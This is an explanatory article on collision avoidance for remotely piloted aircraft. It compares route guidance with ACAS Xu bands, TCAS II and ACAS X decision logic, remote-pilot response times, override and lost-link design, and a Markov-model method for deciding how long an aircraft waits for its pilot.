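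Erik Theunissen's point at the 2018 workshop was also about missing information. He said that a traffic display doesn't show which aircraft have people in them. According to the National Academies, he was answering Jay Shively of NASA, who had said that pilots always say yes when asked whether they want something in the cockpit. Shively worried that extra information could bias pilots and make them perform worse. Theunissen replied that pilots already had this information, and suggested that the standards writers consider whether displays should include it.

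A remote pilot who has to pass uncomfortably close to one of two aircraft would presumably rather it were the unmanned one, although the right-of-way rules do not mention that preference. A label on each aircraft's symbol could show the pilot which one is unmanned, and the software could receive the same data. Someone would still have to decide how much that fact should count, but designers and regulators could do so before the flight, with more time to think.

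Predicting what an unknown pilot will do next is harder to turn into data, because a light aircraft that has not filed a flight plan has no route to share, and its pilot may not have decided where to turn. Bleakley and Sunil recommend training remote pilots to consider how another aircraft is behaving as well as where it is. A pilot may predict the aircraft's path better than software that extends its current track in a straight line, but Bleakley and Sunil's trials did not compare the two.

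### Bands or a recommended route

If designers can obtain the other aircraft's route, they can recommend a complete path around it instead of only marking unsafe headings. *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches. One system, the well-clear guidance in ACAS Xu, uses 13 bands, each 15 degrees wide, and updates them every second. It uses the aircraft's current positions and movements but not their intended routes. In the other, an experimental system developed at NLR, the aircraft share their routes and the software plans a path that keeps them apart and still gets both to their destinations.

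Nine professional remote pilots watched videos of each system. The videos showed two drones flying at 8,000 feet and 120 knots on paths that crossed at 45 or 90 degrees. In the ACAS Xu videos, a simulated pilot turned left toward the nearest edge of the bands, turned back when the bands receded, and repeated this several times. At 90 degrees, the drone eventually passed one nautical mile ahead of the other. At 45 degrees, it ended up flying parallel to the other drone and never got past it. With route guidance, the drone turned right early and passed 1.3 nautical miles behind the other at both angles.

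Eight of the nine pilots preferred route guidance, and the ninth had no preference. The pilots rated it as more competent, more trustworthy and less risky. This complicates the case for a cap on automation, because the preferred system is the more automated one. Route guidance recommends one option instead of only narrowing the options, which places it higher on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A rule that capped well-clear guidance at a choice of safe headings would forbid route guidance.

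Several pilots objected to the ACAS Xu videos, saying that they would have turned right at the start, through a wider part of the bands, to pass behind the other drone. They knew where both drones were going, and saw that the nearest safe heading would not take their own drone in a useful direction. So they were partly objecting to the simulated pilot, who followed the bands without that judgment. A real pilot could have used the same bands differently, and Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that having pilots watch instead of fly may have put ACAS Xu at a disadvantage.

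These ratings do not measure safety. Both systems kept the drones well clear in every video, so the outcomes could not show which system was safer. The simulated pilot responded within one second and did not talk to a controller. No third aircraft appeared, and the other drone stayed on its declared route. The study does not show what a pilot would do if the recommended route were wrong.

Trust helps only if it rises and falls with the system's reliability, and an experiment can test this only if it includes failures. A pilot who trusts a clear and stable display may accept a bad route more readily than one who finds the display confusing. The ratings may also have depended on what the pilots had seen before. Those who watched route guidance first rated ACAS Xu as riskier than did those who started with ACAS Xu, although the videos were the same. The groups had only four and five people,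 so this difference could be due to chance.

The display that pilots like better may not keep them better informed. After each video, the pilots had to pick which of six pictures matched the two drones' tracks. They were right 78% of the time with ACAS Xu and 81% with route guidance, a difference too small to be meaningful with nine pilots.

Earlier simulations by NLR come closer to measuring safety. In a set of horizontal encounters with sensor errors and varying delays, aircraft using ACAS Xu lost well clear in 25% of runs, while those using route guidance never did. But the ACAS Xu figure depends on how the simulated pilot responds to the bands, which is what the nine pilots criticized. Stroeve and colleagues conclude more generally that when guidance leaves the pilot many choices, designers have to guess how pilots will choose, which makes the tests less certain. A single recommended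 route is easier to test because the pilot mostly either follows it or does not.

That is an advantage of automation, but only when the other aircraft shares its route. The light aircraft in the running example does not share one, so the system lacks the information that made its advice better.

### Negotiating with the controller

A controller sometimes knows another aircraft's intentions, having just given it an instruction. How much the remote pilot can rely on this depends on the airspace. Large unmanned aircraft generally fly under instrument rules. In airspace classes A to C, controllers separate them from all other traffic. In classes D and E, controllers separate them only from other instrument flights, and the remote pilot has to keep clear of aircraft flying under visual rules. In class G, the uncontrolled airspace of the port survey, the remote pilot has to keep clear of all traffic.

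Where a controller is responsible, a remote pilot who reacts too quickly can get in the way. In an earlier round of the NLR trials, in November 2020, controllers often spotted a conflict and began to resolve it just as the detect-and-avoid alert appeared. The remote pilot tended to report traffic that the controllers were already handling, which added to the controllers' workload. Bleakley and Sunil therefore advise pilots to wait briefly after a corrective alert, listen for instructions and see whether the conflict goes away. An aircraft that turned automatically at the first yellow alert would make this problem worse, because it and the controller could resolve the same conflict in incompatible ways.

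Talking on the radio takes time, though. In simulations of an early version of ACAS Xu, which Stroeve and colleagues summarize, pilots took about 17 seconds on average to respond to well-clear guidance, including time on the radio. That leaves 58 seconds if they start with 75 before a loss of well clear, and eight if they start with 25. The pilots in those simulations lost well clear when coordination took too long, when they chose a poor maneuver and when one of them returned to course too soon.

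Software could take over part of this negotiation. Stroeve and colleagues suggest sending a proposed route to the controller over a data link, for information or approval. The controller could then check it against traffic that the unmanned aircraft cannot detect. The remote pilot would not have to describe the maneuver over the radio, and someone with a wider view would still examine it before the aircraft flies it, which is the main benefit of the conversation.

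Sometimes the pilot has no time to call the controller first. In one of the later Rotterdam scenarios, an airliner above the drone began descending by mistake and then descended faster. The first alert came only 18 seconds before the closest approach. It was yellow, which normally means the pilot should call the controller before turning, but the pilot turned left at once, without a clearance. Bleakley and Sunil thought this sensible, and calculated that the turn would have increased the distance at closest approach from 0.3 to 0.7 nautical miles if the airliner had kept descending. Instead, the airliner climbed on an instruction from its own collision avoidance system, and the climb resolved the conflict.

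The turn took the drone three miles off course, where it could have come into conflict with other aircraft, and surprised the controller, who had expected a climb or descent. Once the traffic had passed, the remote pilot explained the turn and asked to fly directly to the next point on the route, which let the controller check the way back before approving it.

A few seconds into the turn, the pilot also missed a resolution advisory from the drone's TCAS II and kept turning. The advisory, "monitor vertical speed", sounds much like the mildest well-clear alert, "traffic, monitor". Afterward he asked whether a pilot should stop a well-clear maneuver when a resolution advisory arrives. Bleakley and Sunil recommend stopping the maneuver and following the advisory immediately.

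## The last seconds: automatic avoidance maneuvers

A resolution advisory settles most of the questions a remote pilot faces earlier in an encounter. It specifies the maneuver, and US rules let the pilot fly it without first getting a new clearance. The pilot must still decide within seconds whether to follow the advisory.

### The time budget

Collision avoidance works only if all of its steps fit into the time before the aircraft meet:

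sensing + alerting + noticing + deciding + link delay both ways + maneuver ≤ time to closest approach

Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at a closing speed of 400 knots, or 0.11 nautical miles every second. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2010), from the European air traffic management organization EUROCONTROL, requires collision avoidance equipment to have at least a 90% chance of tracking an aircraft ahead by 30 seconds before the closest approach. At that point the two aircraft are 3.3 nautical miles apart. An alert at 25 seconds, the figure in the FAA circular that Scheff lists, comes at 2.8 nautical miles. If the other aircraft has a transponder, sensing and alerting are therefore largely over with 25 seconds left.

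A TCAS II resolution advisory (RA) normally calls for a climb or descent at 1,500 feet a minute, entered with a vertical acceleration of 0.25 g. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) calculates that an aircraft in level flight needs 3.1 seconds to reach that rate. After that it gains or loses 25 feet every second. The worked example of TCAS in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) uses a required separation of 400 feet. Changing height by that much takes about 17.6 seconds, which leaves 7.4 seconds for noticing, deciding and the radio link.

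Remote pilots can easily take longer than that. Kenny and Fern, in *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, timed pilots in a NASA simulator. Pilots who had to edit the altitude in the flight plan took 10.75 seconds on average, and those who only had to accept or reject a proposed change took 3.45. A satellite link can add up to two seconds. The table applies these figures to the 25-second budget, assuming the unmanned aircraft starts in level flight and the other aircraft stays at the same altitude.

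| Who starts the maneuver | Delay after the alert | Distance closed during the delay | Height change at 1,500 feet a minute | Height change at 1,000 feet a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft, immediately | 0 seconds | 0 | 590 feet | 400 feet |
| A pilot on board, at the speed TCAS II allows for | 5 seconds | 0.6 nautical miles | 460 feet | 320 feet |
| A remote pilot who accepts a proposed change | 5.45 seconds | 0.6 nautical miles | 450 feet | 310 feet |
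| A remote pilot who edits the flight plan | 12.75 seconds | 1.4 nautical miles | 270 feet | 190 feet |

When the pilot edits the flight plan, half the available time passes before the aircraft moves, and it falls short of the 400-foot separation goal. The 270 feet it achieves is still well outside the 100 feet that defines a near mid-air collision, so a slow response can be good enough when the tracking is accurate and the other aircraft behaves predictably.

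Late detection removes that margin. If a radar first picks up a light aircraft without a transponder at two nautical miles, only 18 seconds remain, even if the software needs no time to form a track. In that time, the pilot who edits the flight plan would change the unmanned aircraft's height by about 90 feet, too little to prevent a near mid-air collision if both aircraft started at the same height. An immediate automatic maneuver would change it by about 410 feet.

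The last column of the table shows that a slow climb rate limits what automation can do. At 1,000 feet a minute, the rate of the simulated Reaper in Monk and colleagues' experiment, an aircraft needs the whole 25 seconds to gain 400 feet, even if it responds immediately. For this reason, the versions of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft use lower vertical rates than TCAS II and compensate by also issuing turn advisories.

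The pilot has the least time to respond when an advisory changes. If the other aircraft also starts to climb, TCAS II may strengthen or reverse the first advisory, and then allows the pilot only 2.5 seconds to respond. A two-second link delay would leave a remote pilot half a second to notice, understand and act. A better control panel can considerably speed up the response to the first advisory, but it can't do much to help a pilot respond in half a second.

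Designers could give the remote pilot more time by issuing the alert earlier. A remote pilot who responds by editing the flight plan would need the alert 7.75 seconds sooner, or almost 0.9 nautical miles farther out, to have as much time to maneuver as a pilot on board. EUROCONTROL points out that longer warning times generally produce more nuisance alerts, because more of the aircraft that trigger them would have passed safely anyway. An automatic response can provide similar protection with a shorter warning.

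### How TCAS II chooses a maneuver

TCAS II projects both aircraft forward in straight lines at their present speeds and issues an alert if the time to their closest approach and their distance at that point are both below set thresholds. The first alert is usually a traffic alert, which helps the pilot find the other aircraft. A resolution advisory follows if the threat becomes serious enough.

According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS II chooses an advisory in two steps. It first projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each starting after a five-second pilot delay, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation at the closest approach. It then tries the advisories in that direction from weakest to strongest and issues the first one that achieves the required separation. In their example, the aircraft should go down. Limiting the climb to 500 feet a minute or leveling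 off would not produce the required 400 feet of separation. Descending at 1,500 feet a minute would, so TCAS II issues that advisory instead of the stronger one for 2,500 feet a minute.

When both aircraft have TCAS II, they coordinate their maneuvers. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses its maneuver first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb", which restricts the other to maneuvers in the opposite direction.

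Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS II cut the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it, and about 62 when both had it and both crews responded to its advisories.

TCAS II needs many more rules than these to handle uncertain tracks, multiple intruders and changes to advisories it has already issued. The rules interact, so a small change to one can alter the collision risk or the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict. TCAS II has also produced more nuisance alerts as traffic has become denser. Both problems led the FAA to support a different design.

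### How ACAS X chooses a maneuver

ACAS X replaces most of the rules with a table of costs that its designers compute before any flight. They treat the encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. It has four parts:

- **States.** For climbs and descents, a state consists of the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.
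- **Actions.** These are the available advisories, including no advisory.
- **Probabilities.** The model gives the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. It includes random accelerations by the other aircraft and a random delay before the pilot responds.
- **Costs.** A collision has a very large cost. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a small one.

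The cost of taking action a in state s is then

C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min C(s′, a′)

where c is the immediate cost, P is the probability of moving to the next state s′, and the minimum is the cost of the best action available there. The sum covers every possible next state. The computation starts with the states in which no time remains, where the outcome is already known, and works backward one step at a time.

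Suppose, using invented numbers, that ACAS X assigns a penalty of 10,000 points to a collision and 50 to an advisory. If the chance of a collision is 0.2% without an advisory and 0.1% with an advisory to climb, the expected penalty is 20 points for doing nothing and 60 for advising a climb, so ACAS X issues no advisory. If the chances rise to 3% and 0.5%, the expected penalties are 300 and 100 points, so it advises a climb.

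In flight, the sensors do not give the exact state, so the software assigns a probability to each of several possible states. It looks up the penalty for every action in each state from a table, averages each action's penalties weighted by those probabilities, and picks the action with the lowest average. This takes very little computing, but the table is large enough that researchers have tried compressing it with neural networks.

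The method can lead to decisions that a simple time threshold would not. When both aircraft are level at nearly the same height, it may be better to wait briefly to see whether the other aircraft will pass above or below. With several intruders, ACAS X finds each maneuver's worst result against any of them and picks the maneuver whose worst result is the least bad. If two intruders are equally close on either side, it may not turn.

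ACAS X calculates whether traffic is a threat and which way to go, both of which pilots traditionally judged themselves. People still have to judge how many needless maneuvers are worth accepting to prevent one collision. They make that judgment when they set the system's costs, months or years beforehand, and it applies to every flight.

The variables do not include right of way. This omission would matter a great deal while the aircraft are still well clear, but EUROCONTROL writes that once a collision is imminent, nobody can rely on the right-of-way rules to coordinate the two aircraft. The pilot of a light aircraft with priority may not have seen the drone, and waiting for that pilot to act would waste the remaining time.

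### From the advisory to the controls

Scheff lists six steps for executing an advisory automatically: the system receives the advisory, alerts the remote pilot, allows time to intervene if appropriate, commands the flight controls, lets the pilot monitor the maneuver and signals its completion. A 2018 draft from the RTCA committee on detect and avoid adds requirements for several of these steps. The pilot must have a ready way to disarm the function without disturbing the autopilot's current mode. The aircraft must start the maneuver within five seconds of the advisory. The maneuver continues until the conflict is over, the pilot disengages the function, the aircraft reaches a region where advisories are blocked, or a more urgent alert such as a stall warning takes priority.

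The five-second limit matches the delay that TCAS II allows a pilot on board, so an automatic system that uses all five seconds is no faster than a pilot on board who responds on time. Five seconds would also be slightly too short for the average pilot in Kenny and Fern's experiment to veto the maneuver, because the pilot's answer would arrive after 5.45 seconds over a satellite link. Only 2.5 seconds are allowed after a reversed advisory, so a veto period would be almost useless in that case.

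### Two experiments with remote pilots

Kenny and Fern's six pilots had between 250 and 5,300 flight hours but no experience with unmanned aircraft. Each flew four 45-minute missions through the busy airspace around Los Angeles, one at each of four levels of automation. At the manual level, the pilot selected the next point on the route and typed in a new altitude. At the second level, called "knobs", the pilot changed the altitude with a quicker control. At the third, the software proposed a change that the pilot could accept or reject, and made the change itself if the pilot did nothing for five seconds. (Kenny and Fern call this management by exception, but on Sheridan and Verplank's scale it is level 6.) At the fourth, the aircraft responded immediately.

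| Level of automation | Average response time | Advisories correctly followed |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 10.75 seconds | 74% |
| Knobs | 12.20 seconds | 64% |
| Accept or reject, with automatic action after five seconds | 3.45 seconds | 90% |

(At the fully automatic level, the pilots had nothing to respond to.)

The control meant to be quick was slower than typing, although with six pilots the difference may be due to chance. Pilots using it began to change course before an advisory in 42% of the cases they responded to, because they expected the change to take too long. The 90% figure is partly due to the software, because it includes cases in which the pilot ran out of time and the aircraft complied by itself.

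Some pilots failed to comply with an advisory because they typed the wrong altitude or turned instead of climbing. Others did not think a collision would happen, which could be a good reason for a pilot in a cockpit. Unless following an advisory would endanger the aircraft, FAA guidance lets a crew disregard it only if they can see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. A remote pilot cannot see the other aircraft, so Kenny and Fern argue that the same guidance should lead to 100% compliance.

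They also conclude that the pilot should stay "on the loop", able to override the automation, because workload was lower with the accept-or-reject design than with full automation. Their figures do not support this. Physical workload was rated almost the same for both, at 2.21 and 2.29 out of 10, and time pressure was higher with accept-or-reject, at 4.43 against 3.93. There may still be good reasons to keep an override.

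*Detect and Avoid (DAA) Automation Maneuver Study* (Bartik, Darrah and colleagues, 2017) reports a US Air Force experiment on when the automation should take over. Twenty-two pilots, most of whom flew large military drones, each completed six short simulated flights. The pilots could always maneuver first. In half of the flights, an algorithm would take over to prevent a loss of well clear, and in the other half only to prevent a near mid-air collision.

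The earlier takeover did not reduce how often the aircraft lost well clear, which happened in 13.6% of the flights. When it did happen, the aircraft regained a safe distance sooner if the algorithm could step in early. That comparison is based on at most 18 flights, so it is only suggestive.

Bartik and colleagues expected an algorithm designed to work without people to choose different maneuvers from pilots, but it went in the same direction as the pilots in five of the six encounters. In one of these, two aircraft approached from the same side, and 10 of the 20 pilots who responded climbed 500 feet. The algorithm also climbed 500 feet and turned slightly right.

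The main difference was that the pilots maneuvered earlier than the automation. One pilot wrote that the automation "made good decisions about how to maneuver, just not timely". Several wanted to see the planned maneuver during the countdown and to have a button that would start it early. Such a button would let a pilot only speed up the maneuver, whereas a cap that requires the pilot's approval would let the pilot only delay it.

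These were simple encounters with one or two intruders, and the pilots did not need a controller's permission to maneuver. Agreement between pilots and software also doesn't prove that either was right. Still, if a pilot would usually have chosen the same direction as the software, waiting for the pilot's confirmation adds little.

### How airline crews respond

Airline crews are a useful comparison because they are trained, can see outside and have no link delay. Michalski and Drozdowski, of EUROCONTROL, used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace to study how crews responded to 1,176 resolution advisories. They could assess 1,032 responses after eight seconds and, for longer-lasting advisories, 875 after 12 seconds.

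| Response | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% |
| In the opposite direction | 34% | 17% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% |

The eight-second figures are a little unfair to crews, because a correct response to a climb advisory can fall just short at that point. A crew that takes the permitted five seconds and then accelerates normally from level flight reaches the required rate after 8.1 seconds. The drop in opposite responses by 12 seconds also suggests that some of these crews were late rather than defying the advisory. Radar updates only every four seconds, which makes the timing even less certain.

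But lateness does not explain every failure to follow an advisory. Even after 12 seconds, crews had correctly followed only 21% of climb advisories and 31% of descend advisories. Above about 29,000 feet, they had correctly followed only 5 of 18 climb advisories at the 12-second mark. A common defense is that pilots see the other aircraft and sensibly decide they don't need to maneuver, but this is less plausible at high altitude, where closing speeds are higher. Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate the reasons, so their data don't show how many of these decisions were sound.

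They report that aircraft whose crews followed the advisory passed with more vertical separation. FlightGlobal adds that cases of sharply reduced separation after an incorrect response were too rare to support statistically significant conclusions.

*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports better compliance than the radar figures show. Pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, and complied fully in 68% of the runs. The difference is at least partly due to how compliance was measured, since a pilot who is briefly wrong still scores well on a duration measure but can fail a check made at a single moment. Training improved compliance.

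An automatic response raised the share of runs with full compliance, but it greatly lowered the percentage of compliance for crossing climbs, in which the aircraft has to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Coupling an advisory to the autopilot may therefore not solve the problem for every kind of encounter, so a regulator would want to see results for each type of advisory as well as the average.

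### The Überlingen collision

The best-known case of a crew acting against an advisory is the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany. One crew descended on a controller's instruction, although their TCAS advisory was to climb. The other crew also descended, following their own advisory.

The coordination between the two systems made this especially dangerous. Because TCAS II sends two aircraft in opposite directions, a crew that does the opposite of its advisory goes the same way as the other aircraft. Ignoring the advisory and flying level would have been safer than reversing it. EUROCONTROL also warns that a pilot who is sure the traffic is harmless may be looking at the wrong aircraft.

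An automatic response on the aircraft whose crew followed the controller might well have prevented the accident. But Katz and colleagues treat the collision as a case where TCAS II coped badly because people behaved in ways its logic was not designed for. An unmanned aircraft that always follows its advisory will still meet aircraft whose crews do not. Its software therefore has to detect when the other aircraft is maneuvering the wrong way and change its own maneuver. The 2.5-second allowance for such changes is the hardest for a remote pilot to meet.

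### Automatic responses on airliners and the Triton

Airbus cites crews' poor compliance with advisories as one reason for AP/FD TCAS, which helps pilots follow them through the autopilot or the flight director, a display that guides hand flying. According to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*, the company equipped the A380 and A350 to start the required climb or descent without pilot action, partly because it worried that crews would respond too slowly or wrongly.

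These are large passenger aircraft with pilots on board. A cap requiring a remote pilot to approve every avoidance maneuver would therefore hold a drone with nobody on board to a stricter standard than some airliners meet now. The comparison is imperfect because an airline crew can look outside and take over without waiting for a radio signal, but those advantages make the crew's approval more useful than a remote pilot's.

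The US Navy faced this problem with the Triton, which is flown remotely. The FAA had ruled in 2011 that TCAS II was unacceptable by itself for unmanned aircraft because of their delays and different flight characteristics. In 2018, according to the National Academies, the Navy planned to install ACAS Xu instead.

To save time, Marcie Langelier wanted the function to be both automatic and on board. It has to be automatic to avoid waiting for the pilot to respond. It also has to be on board, because a computer in the control station would still have to receive data and send commands over the radio link, which adds delay.

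Langelier wanted the pilot to learn as soon as possible after the maneuver that it had happened and how far it had taken the aircraft off its planned path. She also suggested that the interface might take some control away from the pilot and gray out information during the event. That is hard to reconcile with the override she wanted, because a pilot who cannot see the situation has little basis for stopping the maneuver.

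### When an automatic maneuver would be a mistake

EUROCONTROL favors allowing automatic responses but lists situations in which one would be undesirable. Two drones may be flying in formation, or one may be intercepting another aircraft. Aircraft approaching parallel runways may briefly head toward each other before they line up. An engine failure may leave the drone unable to climb. A second avoidance system on the same aircraft may recommend a different maneuver, or the pilot may have other information showing that the two aircraft will pass safely.

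In most of these cases, the relevant fact is known before the advisory. The pilot knows about a planned formation or interception and can change the system's settings in advance. The aircraft can detect its own engine failure, and the standard already lets an installation block climb advisories that the aircraft cannot fly. Designers can decide which of two avoidance systems has priority. The last case is the hardest, because the pilot has better information about this particular aircraft but only seconds to use it.

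Changing the settings in advance has its own risk, because someone has to change them back. Airline crews sometimes switch TCAS II to a mode that gives traffic alerts but no resolution advisories, typically for parallel approaches. In two weeks of data on 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 that spent at least five minutes in this mode above about 10,000 feet, where parallel approaches would not be the reason. They believe most of those crews had selected the wrong mode, but could not rule out equipment faults.

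## Override, lost link and one pilot with several aircraft

A crew that leaves TCAS II in the wrong mode has overridden it without meaning to. Remote pilots can make the same mistake. Unlike airline crews, they also have to send an override over a radio link that adds delay and sometimes fails, and each pilot may have several aircraft to watch. Any rule that keeps a human in control of the avoidance maneuver depends on the pilot having a usable override, a working link and enough attention for each aircraft.

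### What an override has to do

A remote pilot can disarm the automatic function before an encounter or abort a maneuver that has already begun. RTCA's 2018 draft requires a ready way to disarm and re-arm the function and, according to Scheff, a display that unambiguously shows the modes of the autopilot and collision avoidance system before, during and after the maneuver. The display must also make mode changes clear and indicate if the aircraft's performance limits prevent it from flying the maneuver.

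Scheff lists a manual override or abort only as something designers should "consider including". AEP-80, a NATO airworthiness standard for unmanned helicopters, covers aborting. It also calls for showing the pilot the path and speed the aircraft is about to fly and, during the maneuver, how far it has departed from its planned path. Without that information, a pilot could abort but would have little basis for deciding when to.

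Scheff's wording is firmer for the automatic return to course, which the pilot must be able to inhibit, disengage or override. The difference is sensible because by then the pilot has time to check the route back for other traffic.

The third source, 14 CFR 25.1329, is the US certification rule for autopilots on large airplanes. It requires that overriding the autopilot not create a hazard, and that engaging or disengaging it cause no more than a minor disturbance to the flight path. The rule is written for a pilot in a cockpit who takes hold of the controls and keeps flying. Many remote pilots have no such controls, so the aircraft's path after an abort depends on which autopilot mode takes over. If the autopilot was holding 8,000 feet when the advisory arrived and returns to that altitude after the abort, the aircraft will descend toward the traffic it was climbing away from. For the return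 to course, the RTCA draft requires predictable and immediate control of the aircraft as soon as the pilot disengages the function, and an aborted avoidance maneuver needs this even more.

### How a pilot can make a correct maneuver worse

In the time budget for the last seconds, an aircraft that starts climbing at 1,500 feet a minute as soon as the alert arrives gains about 590 feet in the 25 seconds before the closest approach. If the pilot decides that the climb is a mistake and the pilot's command reaches the aircraft ten seconds after the alert, the aircraft has already gained about 210 feet.

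If the command is to level off, the aircraft is about 250 feet above its original height when it passes the other one, instead of 590 feet. This still avoids a near mid-air collision if the other aircraft stays level. If the command is to descend at 1,500 feet a minute, the aircraft takes about six seconds to reverse its climb and then descends for the remaining nine. At the closest approach, it is within about ten feet of its original height, which is also the other aircraft's height.

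Either a climb or a descent would have worked if the aircraft had started it immediately and kept to it. The danger comes from changing direction halfway, so an override that only stops a maneuver is much safer than one that also lets the pilot command the opposite one before the traffic has passed.

Delay makes this kind of mistake more likely. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a review of the human factors of remote flying, Hobbs quotes a pilot who could not tell whether an aircraft had leveled off at 5,000 feet as commanded. The throttle had stuck, and the pilot noticed the problem only when the aircraft was 300 feet too high. If a pilot overrides an avoidance maneuver because the aircraft does not seem to be climbing, the display may be out of date.

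Pilots do sometimes correct the automation's mistakes. Another pilot in Hobbs's review put an aircraft into a holding pattern, and it turned the wrong way. The pilot overrode it and tried again, but it turned the wrong way a second time before the pilot redirected it. A pilot has time for a second attempt in a holding pattern, but generally not in the last 25 seconds before a collision.

### Watching instead of flying

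An override protects against a bad maneuver only if the pilot is paying attention and understands what the aircraft is doing. Pilots who mostly supervise may struggle with both. Hobbs cites research that found high levels of boredom, reduced mood and chronic fatigue among pilots of the Predator, a US Air Force drone. He thinks staying vigilant with too little to do may become one of the greatest human factors problems in remote flying. Removing distractions can make the problem worse, because tired people find it harder to stay alert in a quiet, comfortable room. His suggestions include letting pilots work standing up and using vigilance monitors like those in locomotive cabs.

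When an alert sounds, a pilot who has only been watching the aircraft may notice it quickly but still have to work out the aircraft's mode, its clearance and the nearby traffic before judging whether the maneuver makes sense. A pilot who has been flying the aircraft usually knows these already. Hobbs mentions a remote pilot who was apparently unaware that the aircraft was flying upside down shortly before it crashed. The mode display in the RTCA draft would help by showing what the aircraft is doing, but the pilot would still have to judge whether the maneuver is appropriate.

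### The ground collision system on US fighters

In 2014, the US Air Force began fielding the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter. The system compares the aircraft's projected path with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is seconds from hitting the ground, the system takes control from the pilot, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control.

Its designers required it first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to avoid collisions. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them, so the designers made it act only after an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. The pilot can still override it. By the early 2020s, its developers credited it with saving about ten aircraft. In some of these cases the pilot had passed out during a hard turn, so a system that needed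 the pilot's approval would have failed.

The F-16 shows that pilots and an air force will accept automatic control in an emergency, but avoiding the ground is easier than avoiding another aircraft, because the ground does not move or require coordination. Acting at the last possible moment is also riskier with traffic, since the other aircraft may maneuver when little time remains to respond. A remote pilot, who cannot look outside, has less reason than a fighter pilot to want the automation to wait that long. The number of aircraft saved also does not show how often the system pulled up needlessly.

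### What a cap does when the link fails

A lost link is the unmanned equivalent of a pilot falling unconscious. Hobbs divides it into three stages. In the first, the aircraft keeps following the pilot's last command while a timer runs. If the timer runs out, the second stage begins and the aircraft starts a lost-link procedure, such as climbing to regain the signal or flying to a preset point. In the third, the link returns and the pilot resumes control. The timer is necessary because some outages last only milliseconds, and an aircraft that changed course at every one would disrupt other traffic. The procedure may have to start after a few seconds near an airport, but elsewhere the aircraft may be able to continue safely for much longer.

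A lost-link procedure determines where the aircraft flies but does not by itself keep it away from traffic. If a light aircraft crosses its path during the outage, the software can detect the threat and select a climb. But if a cap requires the pilot's approval for the climb, the software cannot get it without the link, and the aircraft is permitted only to continue on its path.

A cap that allows automatic maneuvers only if the pilot can stop them has the same problem if read literally, because this pilot cannot stop them. A cap that requires time for a veto would let the aircraft maneuver, since the pilot has not objected, but silence does not show approval when the pilot does not know about the maneuver.

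The obvious remedy is an exception for lost link, but that requires defining when the link is lost. If the exception starts with the lost-link procedure, the aircraft still has no permitted response while a timer delays that procedure, and the delay can last longer than the whole encounter. Pilots can also lengthen the delay. One pilot, whose aircraft kept turning for home during short outages, set the timer to just under the length of the mission, which would have made an exception tied to it almost useless.

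The exception could instead apply whenever the pilot's answer can no longer arrive in time. That would protect the aircraft, but it would also allow automatic execution when the pilot or the link was too slow, even though the link was working, which is much of what the cap was meant to prevent.

An aircraft that uses the exception also needs an automatic function that is safe enough to operate with nobody watching. A regulator would have to explain why the same function is unacceptable when a pilot is watching. One possible answer is that outages are rare. During an outage, a mediocre automatic maneuver may be better than none, while the rest of the time a pilot may do better than the software. But this justifies the cap only if pilots do better than the software when the link works.

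Hobbs expects that unmanned aircraft with ACAS Xu will probably have to respond to resolution advisories automatically, because the link can drop out and the response must be fast. The maneuver may well surprise the controller. The pilot's voice usually travels over the same link as the commands, so losing the link cuts off both. One crew in Hobbs's review took several minutes to find the controller's telephone number.

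### Computing how long to wait for the pilot

Often the link is only slow, and the pilot's command would arrive within a few more seconds. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021) presents a method for deciding how long the aircraft can safely wait. The method assumes that the aircraft can avoid traffic by itself and that the round-trip delay is 0.2 to 10 seconds.

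Like ACAS X, the method uses a Markov decision process that designers solve before the flight. Its inputs are the other aircraft's speed and heading, its three-dimensional position relative to the unmanned aircraft, and the relative vertical speed of the two. The model divides these into 72,000 states. In the model, the other aircraft may randomly turn, change speed or change its rate of climb each second.

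The unmanned aircraft has two choices, to wait or to start an avoidance maneuver. Maneuvering scores zero. Each second of waiting scores

R = 1 − min(1220 / h, 122 / v)

where h is the predicted horizontal miss distance and v the vertical separation, both in meters. The thresholds are about 4,000 and 400 feet. If h is 610 and v is 61, the score is 1 − 2 = −1, so waiting is worse than maneuvering. If v is 244 instead, the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because enough vertical separation makes the small horizontal distance acceptable.

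The model also has to consider what may happen next. In simplified form, the value of a state s is

V(s) = max { 0, Σ P(s′ | s) · [R(s′) + γ V(s′)] }

where P is the probability of moving to state s′ and γ, a number below 1, gives later seconds slightly less weight. The aircraft should wait if the sum is positive and maneuver if it is not.

Tabassum and Bai then calculate a waiting time for every state. They average the times that all possible paths take to reach a loss of well clear, weighting each path by its probability. The resulting "wait map" has times from 1 to 40 seconds, mostly between 5 and 10. The times are shorter when the aircraft meet head-on than when one overtakes the other.

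An average can mislead here. If two equally likely paths lead to a loss of well clear in 4 and 16 seconds, the average is 10 seconds, but half the time the aircraft has only 4. Tabassum and Bai therefore have the aircraft wait only if the map gives at least four seconds and a separate projection shows no imminent loss of well clear. Otherwise, the onboard system takes over. The aircraft repeats this check as the encounter develops.

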